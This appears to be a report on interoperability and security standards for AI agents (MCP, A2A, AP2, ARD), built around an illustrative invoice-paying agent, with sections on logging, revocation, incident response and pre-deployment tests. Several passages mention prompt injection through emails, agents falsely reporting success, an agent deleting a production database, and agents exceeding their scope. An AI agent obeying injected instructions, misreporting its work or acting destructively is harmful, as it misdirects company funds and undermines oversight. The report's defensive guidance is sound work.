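| Mandate | Content | When software uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent mandate | What the agent may buy, within which limits and until when | The buyer will not be present at the purchase |
| Cart mandate | The exact items, price and seller | The buyer approves one particular purchase |
| Payment mandate | The payment details and the fact that an agent took part | The bank or card network assesses the payment |

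Imagine the supplier credits the two missing chairs and the office still needs them. A purchasing manager could sign an intent mandate for two chairs at no more than $210 each, valid until Friday. The agent would look for a seller, and the seller would commit to its offer by signing the cart. Software at the seller or the payment company could then compare the cart with the manager's limits. If the manager preferred to approve the purchase personally, they would sign the final cart instead of the intent mandate. In a later dispute, the signatures would help show whether the manager had approved too much, the agent had gone beyond its limits or the seller had delivered the wrong goods.

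A mandate proves that someone used the manager's key, but not that the manager read the terms. Its limits also need to be well chosen, since "office furniture up to $10,000" would allow many unsuitable purchases. For routine invoices, AP2 adds little to the example company's existing controls, because a purchase order already records what the company agreed to buy. AP2 would be more useful if the company let an agent place new orders with unfamiliar sellers.

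### What A2A leaves open

Ghumare lists four matters that version 1.0 does not settle. Each of them leaves a job for the company.

| Missing part | What A2A offers | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A standard registry | A fixed location for each card, and the option of private catalogues | Keep its own list of approved agents |
| A shared meaning for skills | Names, descriptions, keywords and examples | Test what each agent does, and choose agents by fixed rules |
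| A format for tenants | A piece of text that directs a request to the right customer's area | Ask how the provider separates its customers |
| Payment | Nothing, though AP2 can run beside it | Keep payments in its own payment service |

Automatic selection is risky because skills have no shared definitions. Two suppliers could both advertise "invoice correction" when one agent only explains an error and the other immediately issues a new invoice. A model choosing by these descriptions could not reliably distinguish the two agents, and the difference affects the company's accounts.

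The tenant field matters when one provider runs agents for many customers behind a single address. A2A lets each provider decide what the text in this field means, and the client copies it from the card into its requests. A client could therefore enter another customer's value. Lin advises operators to tie each tenant to the caller's verified identity, so that the credential, not the text in the request, determines whose data the agent can see. The company can check this with two test accounts, as it would for an MCP connector.

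## The companies and bodies setting the standards

A2A will get a standard registry or shared definitions of skills only if the companies behind it agree on them, and many of those companies compete. Google created A2A and Anthropic created MCP, but both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's key backers include Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*.

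### Why competitors want common standards

Without a shared standard, each kind of agent needs its own connection to each application. Linking agents from five companies to 40 business applications would take 200 connections. With a shared standard, each of the 45 products has to support it only once.

Standards also make it easier to change suppliers. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told a panel that, before MCP, a company that had connected its systems to one vendor's model had to rewrite everything to switch (Digital Watch, *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). With MCP, the illustrative company could move its invoice agent from Claude to Gemini and keep its connectors, but it would still have to repeat its trial on past invoices because the two models may fail on different cases.

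An agent that cannot reach the finance system is of little use to an accounts-payable department, and Anthropic would have struggled to persuade hundreds of software companies to build connectors for Claude alone. Connectors that also work with other agents do make it easier for Anthropic's customers to leave.

### Where their interests part

The Information observed in December 2025 that agents can automate office work properly only if agent makers and business application companies agree on how to connect their products. Agent makers want wide access because an agent becomes more valuable with every application it can reach. Application companies hold their customers' records and want to decide which agents may use them and how.

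Salesforce argues that when teams set up agents on different platforms, IT managers can no longer see what the agents do or govern them. This is a real problem for customers, but Salesforce also has a commercial interest in raising it, because it sells both the application and its own platform for agents.

The two sides also compete over where employees start their work. According to *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI*, a June 2026 article by 李 summarising The Information's reporting, Anthropic and OpenAI want employees to reach every business application through Claude or ChatGPT. Microsoft, Google and Salesforce want employees to reach outside AI services from products such as GitHub Copilot, Gemini and Salesforce's CRM software. A finance vendor can favour its own agent when clerks start in its product, but its system becomes one data source among many when they start in ChatGPT.

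Google and Microsoft sell both agents and business software. This may be why they support standards for opening other companies' applications to agents as well as standards for governing access to their own.

### From company projects to a shared foundation

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic introduces MCP |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A |
| May 2025 | Microsoft publicly backs MCP and shared standards for agents |
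| June 2025 | A2A moves to the Linux Foundation |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
| December 2025 | The Agentic AI Foundation opens, with MCP as one of its first three projects |
| March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0 |
| August 2026 | A2A joins MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation |

Microsoft's support mattered because it was a competitor with a huge number of business customers. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, compared MCP to the protocols that helped spread the web in the 1990s, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral. He said open protocols would let everyone shape how agents work together, "not just a handful of companies".

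When Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation a month later, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow supported the move. Microsoft said in the announcement by the Linux Foundation (2025) that open standards are essential but only part of what companies need. IBM merged its own protocol into A2A, which left developers with one fewer standard to choose from.

Three companies supplied the Agentic AI Foundation's first projects. Anthropic contributed MCP; OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to agents; and the payments company Block contributed goose, a program for running agents. The foundation now has ten projects, according to its *AAIF Turns One*, published in December 2026.

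Even so, many protocols remain outside it. *The protocol proliferation problem* (Branscombe, 2026) lists several and quotes the Forrester analyst David Mooter, who calls the situation "a land grab". Some names also overlap. "ACP" can mean IBM's former protocol, the Agent Client Protocol for connecting coding agents to programmers' software, or the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe, so a company whose vendor advertises "ACP support" should ask which one the vendor means. Google has its own standard for shopping, the Universal Commerce Protocol.

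### Declared support and actual use

The published adoption figures are large, but most of them don't measure use in live business processes.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 310 members of the Agentic AI Foundation | Organisations that have joined, up from 49 at the start | Whether they use any of its standards |
| Over 150 organisations behind A2A | Declared supporters | How many run it, and for what |
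| 4.5 billion MCP downloads in a year | Downloads of its software kits | How many are repeats by the same developers or automated systems |
| 89% of surveyed members | Those that use MCP or are evaluating it | How many have gone beyond evaluation |
| 51% of surveyed members | Those that say they run agents in production at scale | Which standards those agents use |

The last two figures come from the foundation's own survey. Organisations that join a body for agent standards are probably keener on agents than most, so the results are weak evidence about businesses in general.

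The evidence for A2A is thinner than for MCP. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (April 2026) reported production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but did not name the companies or give the number of tasks. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms, which makes it available to their customers but doesn't show that many of them use it.

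Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside other apps, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Tencent's WeChat is connecting to phone assistants in the same way, so that users can ask their assistant to send a message or start a call. In business software, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) reports that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use the standard to connect work across their products.

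None of these is a supplier's agent answering a customer's question about missing chairs. Companies may use A2A privately, but the small number of public agent cards suggests that open exchanges between agents of companies that don't already work together are still rare. Before paying for A2A support, the example company should ask the vendor to name a customer that already uses it for live invoice disputes.

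### Agentic Resource Discovery

MCP and A2A define how an agent uses a tool or another agent once it has an address. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), which Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and others announced in June 2026, defines how it could find one. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* compares it to a search engine for agents. It works like this:

1. A company publishes a file on its own website, `ai-catalog.json`, that describes its tools and agents.
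2. Discovery services collect these files and index them.
3. An agent describes its task in ordinary language, such as "correct a supplier's invoice", and a discovery service returns a ranked list of matches, with each one's provider and address.
4. The agent picks one and uses it through MCP, A2A or an ordinary API.

The standard is still at an early stage. *ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) labels version 0.91, from August, a proposal. Its authors come from Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Eight other companies had contributed by launch: Cisco, Databricks, GitHub, GoDaddy, Nvidia, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake. Branscombe gave the same list in October.

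Amazon gave feedback on the specification. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* reproduces an August post in which Amazon explained how its own registry of agents could work with ARD. Anthropic and OpenAI were not among the initial backers, and 李 reports The Information's view that the two companies might ignore a standard that makes their products part of someone else's system. Their customers can still try ARD, because its website has instructions for connecting Claude and ChatGPT.

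Few companies had published a catalog by the end of July. API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), an independent study, checked 37,751 working web domains and found nine publishers, or about one in 4,200, only four of which passed ARD's own test. Of the eleven companies behind the standard, only Hugging Face and Cisco had a catalog on any of the 127 domains checked, and Cisco's failed the test. These figures date from nine weeks after the first draft, so they show that the backers started slowly but are too early to indicate how far ARD will spread.

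API Evangelist sees a bigger obstacle in the lack of agents that read catalogs, which leaves companies little reason to publish them. None of the four discovery services it examined referred agents to another operator's service, and agents searched these services only if a developer had manually configured them to do so.

Automatic discovery also conflicts with the inventory of approved connectors. If the invoice agent needed to convert an unusual document, it could find a conversion service through ARD and send it a supplier's invoice before anyone at the company had heard of the service. Microsoft acknowledges that ARD doesn't replace authentication, authorization, governance or a company's own decisions about whom to trust. The specification forbids treating a high search ranking as a sign that a service is trustworthy.

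specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that a signed catalog proves little if an attacker can also replace the key. The same is true of a signed agent card. ARD is safest through a private discovery service that lists only approved resources, which GitHub's version allows. The accounts-payable agent doesn't need ARD because its nine tools are fixed.

### Government and technical bodies

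NIST is the main public body setting these standards in the United States. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes the aim as encouraging industry-led standards and open protocols. The centre's acting director told the February panel that it planned meetings with schools, hospitals and financial firms to learn what stops them from adopting agents. A hospital might hold back, for example, because it can't reliably test how an agent handles patients' personal data.

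NIST had already asked for comments on agent security in January. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. Respondents also agreed that ordinary security principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government to provide practical guidance, help with sharing information, and promote standards. The summary records opinions and sets no requirements.

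The IETF maintains many of the internet's technical standards, including the parts of OAuth that let an agent obtain a token with limited permissions. It is also developing Transaction Tokens. Anyone can submit a draft, which expires after six months unless someone updates it. A vendor that supports only a draft may have to change its software when the final version appears.

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common security flaws in web applications, has published a list of ten risks for agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) includes it among the references, alongside NIST's security guidance. Reviewers can use the list to check that they have not missed a type of attack, but covering every item does not prove that an agent is safe.

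| Document | Status | Use for a company |
|---|---|---|
| MCP, version of 28 July 2026 | Final release | Ask vendors whether they support this version |
| A2A 1.0 | Stable release | Ask which optional protections the vendor has turned on |
| ARD 0.91 | Proposal | Experiment with a private discovery service |
| OAuth Token Exchange, Rich Authorization Requests and DPoP | Published IETF standards | Require them for sensitive systems that can support them |
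| Transaction Tokens | IETF draft | Try them inside the company's own systems |
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | Initial public draft | Follow the planned demonstration project |
| NIST's summary of responses on agent security | Published report | Compare its concerns with the company's own |
| OpenID Foundation's response to NIST | Published comments | Use its advice on tokens and keys |
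| OWASP's list of agent risks | Published list | Check that a security review covers each risk |
| Coalition for Secure AI's paper on agent identity | Industry guidance | Plan the registration of agents |

In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues outline a possible project and ask what standards companies already use. The paper is therefore further from being a standard than its title might suggest.

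### Whether any of it is binding

These documents are voluntary and have no legal force by themselves. A server that breaks a "must" rule in the MCP specification does not conform to MCP, but its vendor has not broken a law. US officials intend to keep the new agent standards voluntary too. The centre's acting director compared them to car brake lights, which he said are red because industry agreed on the colour, not because the government ordered it.

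US vehicle safety rules require red brake lights, so the comparison also shows how a voluntary standard can become law. A regulator could make a standard for agents mandatory too. Meanwhile, laws on payments, accounting and personal data apply to the company whichever protocol its agent uses.

A contract can make a standard binding much sooner. The illustrative company could require the vendor of its finance connector to:

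- support the July 2026 version of MCP by a fixed date
- identify its authorization server in every reply, which MCP only recommends
- accept only tokens issued for that connector
- give notice before it adds or changes a tool

A contract with a supplier that runs its own agent could require a signed agent card and a separate way to confirm the signing key. Naming the exact version and options is important because a vendor can truthfully advertise "A2A 1.0" without signing its agent card.

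### Do the standards make agents safe?

Supporters often compare agent standards to HTTPS, which protects data travelling between a browser and a website. At the February panel, a Google DeepMind representative recalled that people in the early 1990s thought it insane to enter a card number online, until HTTPS let them do so with confidence.

The comparison is good, but it also shows the limits of such standards. HTTPS encrypts the card number in transit and confirms that the browser has reached the domain in the address bar, yet even a fraudulent shop can have a valid HTTPS connection.

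The false email about a supplier's bank details would get past the agent standards in much the same way. The money would go to the fraudster even though every identity was genuine and no message had been altered.

| Risk | What the standards offer | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone imitates a supplier's agent | Signed agent cards | Obtain the right key separately and check each signature |
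| Someone alters a message on the way | Encrypted connections | Refuse connections without encryption |
| Someone steals a token | Short-lived tokens for one service, tied to a key | Turn these protections on and protect the key |
| An agent asks for more than it may have | Scopes and detailed permissions | Choose the limits and enforce them in the payment service |
| An email contains hidden instructions | No reliable protection | Use narrow tools, a fixed plan and approvals |
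| An agent pays a disputed invoice early | No protection, if the payment is within its permissions | Add a rule about disputes and a daily limit |
| An agent falsely reports success | A field for the status | Check the system of record |

The standards make an agent safer by handling identity, message integrity and the technical side of authorization fairly well. Without them, each vendor would have to design these parts for itself, probably with more mistakes. The company still has to decide what the agent should be allowed to do and check whether it did the job properly.

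At the same panel, Sellitto made a different comparison, to crash-test ratings for cars. Crash tests measure how well a car protects people, whereas MCP and A2A only specify how products communicate. The Agentic AI Foundation plans conformance programmes and security scans for 2027. A conformance test could confirm that a finance connector follows MCP, and a scan might find flaws in its code, but neither would measure how often the agent pays the wrong supplier.

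### Open governance and the power of large vendors

The foundation argues for open governance on the grounds that if one vendor owns a standard, everyone who builds on it depends on that vendor's plans and release dates. Google could have changed A2A to suit Gemini, for instance, and left Microsoft's and Salesforce's customers to adapt. Competitors are more willing to invest in a standard that none of them controls, and IBM's merger and Microsoft's support for MCP are evidence of this.

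Membership also extends beyond technology companies. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that Royal Bank of Canada, the Gates Foundation and NIST itself had joined in the quarter to October 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, says in its *NIST RFI Response* that it belongs to one of the Agentic AI Foundation's working groups. The eight groups cover subjects such as identity, security, regulation and commerce.

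But large vendors can have more influence than other members, because they can pay more engineers to write proposals and review code. Most people will also use the standards through these vendors' products. If Microsoft, Google and Amazon all leave an optional protection off by default, most of their customers will probably leave it off too, whatever the working groups recommend.

Google already encourages ARD through Lighthouse, its widely used program for checking the quality of websites. *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reports that Lighthouse now includes a test for ARD. Website owners pay attention to Lighthouse, so the test could spread a standard that is still only a proposal.

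Discovery deserves the most scrutiny, because an agent will rarely use a service that doesn't appear in its search results. Branscombe makes this point about ARD, and Microsoft concedes that "Whoever runs the discovery service controls the answer set". Microsoft responds that there will be many discovery services and that companies can run their own. A large company can do that, but a small supplier whose agent ranks low on the most popular service could do little about it.

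An open licence provides some protection, because anyone may copy A2A or ARD and develop a separate version if the vendors take the original in a bad direction. But the copy would be of little use if the large vendors' products did not support it.

The illustrative company can protect itself more directly by testing its connectors with a second vendor's agent once a year. If the invoice connector works with only one vendor's agent, the company will learn this before it needs to switch.

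## Logging, stopping and revoking an agent

If the accounts-payable agent schedules a payment that nobody wanted, the company has to find out on whose authority it acted, stop the agent, and revoke its access. The company has to prepare for all three in advance. For example, it can only look up details in a log if they were recorded when the agent acted.

### What a log entry has to contain

Ordinary logs typically record that a payment took place, without linking it to the original request, the approval or any handoff between agents, according to Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. OpenAI publishes a minimum list of contents for agents' logs, and the Coalition for Secure AI adds details such as the version of the policy in force. For the invoice agent, each entry should cover the following:

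| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Person | On whose behalf the agent acted |
| Agent, including its version and running copy | Which program acted |
| Task | What job the agent was doing |
| Tool and destination | What it tried to do, and where |
| Approval and policy decision | Who or what allowed the action, and under which rule |
| Result | What changed |

One log entry records that Maria Lopez asked the agent to pay the invoice for the office chairs, and that a colleague approved the payment because it was above the agent's $5,000 limit.

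```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-07T10:42:16Z",
  "trace_id": "7c1e90b25d3f4a8896e0b14f2ad57c03",
  "person": "maria.lopez@example.com",
  "agent": "spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent",
  "agent_version": "3.2",
  "agent_copy": "copy-2",
  "task": "pay-INV-20417",
  "source": "mailbox-message-5512",
  "tool": "schedule_payment",
  "destination": "https://payments.example.com",
  "payee": "supplier-318-account-1",
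  "amount": "7980.00 USD",
  "policy": "payments-v14",
  "decision": "allowed",
  "approval": {
    "id": "APR-882",
    "by": "daniel.reid@example.com"
  },
  "result": "scheduled for 2026-12-14",
  "payment_id": "PAY-60318"
}
```

The log should take the result of each payment from the payment service, not from the agent's report. When the agent works through the mailbox unattended, the "person" field is empty, so the entry should name the standing rule that permits the work. The log should also record each blocked request so that investigators can tell a failed attempt from a completed payment.

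The gateway and the payment service should write these entries to storage that the agent's credentials do not let it change. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an agent's record of its own actions is useful but cannot prove to an outsider what happened.

### Following a request from one system to the next

Several systems handle each invoice, and each keeps its own log. A trace identifier links their entries. In the common format, W3C Trace Context, it travels in a value like this:

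`00-7c1e90b25d3f4a8896e0b14f2ad57c03-9f2b6c41d8e0a357-01`

The longest part identifies the whole piece of work and stays the same throughout. The part after it identifies the current step. The invoice for the chairs would leave this trail:

1. The email arrives. The harness creates the trace identifier and logs it.
2. The harness calls "look up goods receipt" and includes the value in the request's "_meta" field. The July 2026 version of MCP fixes the value's name, "traceparent", so that different vendors' software can find it.
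3. The finance connector logs the call under the same identifier and passes it on to the finance system with a new step number.
4. The harness asks the supplier's agent about the two missing chairs and sends the identifier in an HTTP header. If the supplier's agent records it, the two companies can later match their logs.

Monitoring software can then show all the steps as a single tree, as the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe. They are also retiring MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for this kind of record, so the company should ask its connector vendors whether they support OpenTelemetry.

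The identifier shows that two entries belong together, but not who acted or with what permission. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore want to extend the format to carry identity, delegation and the current state of authorization. In their example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The traveller's agent, the booking agency's agent or the airline's agent could be at fault, and without linked records the traveller cannot tell which.

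The trail often breaks where one system signs in to the next by an older method. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal, asked for guidance on steps that use cookies, API keys or custom session tokens, which may not identify the original user. The trail can also break when a task is spread over time. If the agent saves an invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, the payment may start a new trace. The company can link the records on either side of a break by logging the invoice number and the other system's reference, such as PAY-60318, with the trace identifier.

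No finished standard covers the whole chain yet. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject in July (Kühlewind, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026) but later held one at its San Francisco meeting (Flanagan, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026). For now, a company that wants a supplier to keep matching records has to require this in the contract.

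### Keeping private content out of the log

A log that copied every email and supplier record would become another store of confidential data. OpenAI recommends keeping references and the details of each decision, and leaving out content that investigators don't need. The sample entry identifies message 5512 without including its text, and refers to the supplier's account without giving the number. It also omits access tokens, which someone reading the log might be able to use.

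Investigators may need the original email to find out whether it contained hidden instructions. It can stay in the mailbox under the usual restrictions, while the log holds its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text. If someone later alters the email, the fingerprint will no longer match. Fingerprints do not hide short values such as account numbers. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possibilities, so a computer could quickly calculate every possible fingerprint and find the match.

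Trace Context also has an optional field called "baggage" for extra details. The harness should not put supplier names or amounts in it, because the field can travel with the request to other companies.

### Stopping the agent does not end its access

Stopping an agent ends the program's work, while revoking its access invalidates its credentials. OpenAI treats these as separate operations because a token may remain valid after the agent stops, and work may continue after the token is revoked.

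Suppose the agent has a token that lasts 60 minutes, much longer than the five minutes recommended earlier. The payment service allows five payments of up to $5,000 in any 15 minutes. At minute 5, a clerk stops the agent and security staff revoke the token, but another program has a working copy.

| Minute | Event | Service checks only the signature and expiry time | Service also checks the token's status |
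|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authorization server issues the token | Accepts the token | Accepts the token |
| 4 | The agent schedules five payments | Accepts them | Accepts them |
| 5 | Staff stop the agent and revoke the token | Still accepts the token | Rejects the token |
| 19 to 49 | The other program tries to schedule 15 more payments | Accepts them | Rejects them |
| 60 | The token expires | Rejects the token | Rejects the token |
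| Payment date | The first five payments fall due | Pays them unless someone cancels | Pays them unless someone cancels |

If the service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, the revoked token works for another 55 minutes and could add $75,000 in payments. The service cannot detect the revocation because the signature is still genuine and the token has not expired. If the service instead checks the token with the authorization server on every request, this adds a short delay, which is worth accepting for payments. If it reuses each result for a minute to save time, the token can work for up to a minute after it is revoked.

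The status check helps only if someone has revoked the token. If the clerk had stopped the agent without revoking its token, the authorization server would have kept reporting the token as valid until minute 60.

Revoking one token is not enough either, because the agent can use its own identity to request another. To cut off the invoice agent completely, the company has to:

1. stop every running copy and anything that restarts them automatically
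2. block the agent's identity, so that the authorization server issues no new tokens
3. revoke its existing tokens, including refresh tokens and any narrower tokens that other services obtained from them
4. cancel work that other services have already accepted

The fourth step is easy to forget. The payment service already has the five payments from minute 4 and can complete them without the agent's token. A supplier's agent may also still be working on a dispute. A2A and MCP's extension for long-running tasks both let a client request cancellation, but staff should check that the work has stopped.

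Responders need their own credential for cancelling payments, because if they relied on the agent's token, revoking it would leave them unable to cancel. The company should also be able to withdraw one power at a time. Turning off the payment role while the agent continues to read invoices does less harm to the business than shutting everything down, and staff may do it sooner when they are unsure.

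### Responding to a batch of wrong payments

Suppose an update to the finance connector drops the field that marks an invoice as disputed. The company's payment rule treats a missing field as "no dispute", so the agent schedules payment of 12 disputed invoices, worth $38,400 in total. The accounts and amounts are correct. A clerk notices after three payments, worth $9,600, have gone out. The other nine, worth $28,800, are still scheduled.

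OpenAI divides the response to an incident into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn.

1. **Stop.** The person on duty turns off the payment role, stops the agent's current payment tasks and revokes its payment tokens. They need a list of running copies and valid tokens, and the payment service's record of the last request it accepted. That record confirms that the stop worked.
2. **Contain.** The clerk puts the nine waiting payments on hold. Security staff search the log for every payment since the connector changed, and check the inventory for other agents that use it. They need the connector's version history, the trace identifiers and the list of waiting payments. They then return to the previous version of the connector or block the new one.
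3. **Recover.** The clerk cancels the nine payments and asks the three suppliers to return the money or agree a credit. Someone corrects the company's books. The evidence at this stage is the payment service's confirmation of each cancellation, the suppliers' replies, and a bank statement that agrees with the corrected books.
4. **Learn.** Developers reproduce the fault in a test system and change the rule so that an invoice with a missing field goes to a clerk. They need the original inputs and the connector's old and new replies. The test should fail under the old rule and pass under the new one before a named person turns payments back on.

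OpenAI advises judging how serious an incident is by what has changed, what is still active and whether other agents are exposed. Here, that means $9,600 already paid, $28,800 waiting, and every other agent that uses the connector.

The *Agentic AI addendum* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls for kill switches and rollback to the last known safe state. Rollback can restore the company's books but cannot recover money that has reached a supplier. Reversals of some kind seem to be common. *Kore.ai survey says firms face unmanaged AI agent risk* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 79% of more than 400 IT business leaders at large US organisations had needed to reverse an agent's action. Kore.ai, which published the survey, sells software for building and managing agents.

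Some accidents happen too fast for people to stop. An agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, so only limits set beforehand could have helped. Software can also respond automatically, for example by turning off payments when the daily totals disagree. OpenAI recommends that companies confine automatic responses to limited actions they have approved in advance, and leave serious or unclear cases to people.

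### Tests before the agent gets more access

The company should run four tests before it turns on payments or raises a limit. The testers should judge each test by what happened in the connected systems, regardless of what the agent reported.

| Test | What the testers do | What counts as a pass | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious document | Send an invoice with hidden instructions and a false bank account | No change to supplier records, no payment to the false account and no unapproved email | New model, new instructions or a new source of documents |
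| Changed connector | Add a tool that changes records, and remove a field that a payment rule uses | The harness blocks the new tool, and invoices without the field go to a clerk | New connector, or a change to the harness or gateway |
| Revocation drill | Stop the agent in the middle of its work, revoke its access and try a saved copy of its token | Every connected system rejects the token within one minute, and staff account for all unfinished work | New connected system or agent, or a change to the sign-in system |
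| Transfer of confidential data | Plant a fake supplier record and try to send it out by email, in a payment reference and through another agent | None of the planted data leaves the company, and the person on duty receives an alert | New data, tool or outside destination |

The one-minute target is an example. The company can set its own by working out how much the agent could do in the time allowed. Under the limits above, the agent could make at most five payments in one minute, totaling no more than $25,000.

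If the model ignores the hidden instructions, the first test does not show whether the payment service would have blocked the payment. The testers should therefore also use the agent's credential to send the forbidden requests directly, including those involving confidential data. A control in ordinary code should block the request every time, so a single failure is enough reason to withhold the new access.

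Teams can do most of this in a test copy with invented records. They also need to run the revocation drill in the live system, at a quiet time, because its tokens may have different settings. OpenAI recommends a new review whenever an agent gets new tools, wider access to data, more autonomy or a different place to run. A new model should also prompt a review.

### Keeping an inventory of agents

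Staff can't stop an agent they don't know about, so the company needs a list of its agents to match its inventory of connectors. The list can start from the agents' directory entries, which already give each agent's version and the person responsible for it. OpenAI also recommends recording the agent's purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The Coalition for Secure AI adds whether the agent is active or retired. The invoice agent's entry should also give a deputy for the person responsible, instructions for stopping the agent, and the date of its last revocation drill.

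A company that lists its agents by asking departments will miss some. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that previously unknown agents turned up most often in internal scripts and automation (51%), platforms for language models (47%), and business software with built-in automation (40%). The company can search those places and compare its list with the tokens and keys that its sign-in systems have issued.

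The company should keep unused agents on the list until it has removed their access. Pogorelec warns that dormant agents keep their credentials (*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, 2026). To retire the invoice agent, the company would have to revoke its identity and tokens, erase its private keys and withdraw any access it had passed to other agents. The company should keep the logs for as long as auditors may need them.

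### How quickly companies can find and stop their agents

Most companies would probably struggle to cut off an agent quickly. In November 2026, the survey platform Gather questioned 214 leaders for NewCore, and two-thirds said they could not do it in a single step (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*). Companies that gave every agent a named owner were almost three times as likely to have a one-step method. The survey cannot show that naming owners caused the difference, because well-run companies may do both. NewCore's chief executive proposes giving no credential to an agent without an owner. This rule is easy to adopt and useful even if it does not make shutdown faster.

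For *The AI Security Gap* (2026), ISACA, a professional association that sells training in AI auditing and security, ran a larger poll about AI systems in general. It questioned more than 3,400 people in fields such as auditing and cybersecurity. 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32% thought it could do so within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented shutdown process that it tested regularly. In an hour, the invoice agent could schedule 20 payments worth $100,000.

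Finding agents is also hard. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January 2026 survey of 418 IT and security professionals, 82% had discovered an unknown agent in the past year, although 68% were confident they could see their agents. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Token Security, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

The alliance's other survey, of 445 professionals in September and November 2025, found that detecting and responding to agent incidents took hours or days. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) discloses that Zenity, another security vendor, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. In the Zenity survey, 47% of respondents reported an incident, compared with 65% in the Token Security survey. Incidents may have become more common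 as agents spread, but differences in the questions and respondents could also explain the gap.

These surveys rely on what people reported about their own organisations, not on timed shutdowns. One real measurement comes from the Drift theft, where twelve days passed before anyone cancelled the stolen tokens. Most of that time probably went on noticing the problem rather than revoking the tokens. A revocation drill would not have measured that delay, so the company should also time how long its staff take to notice a planted fault.
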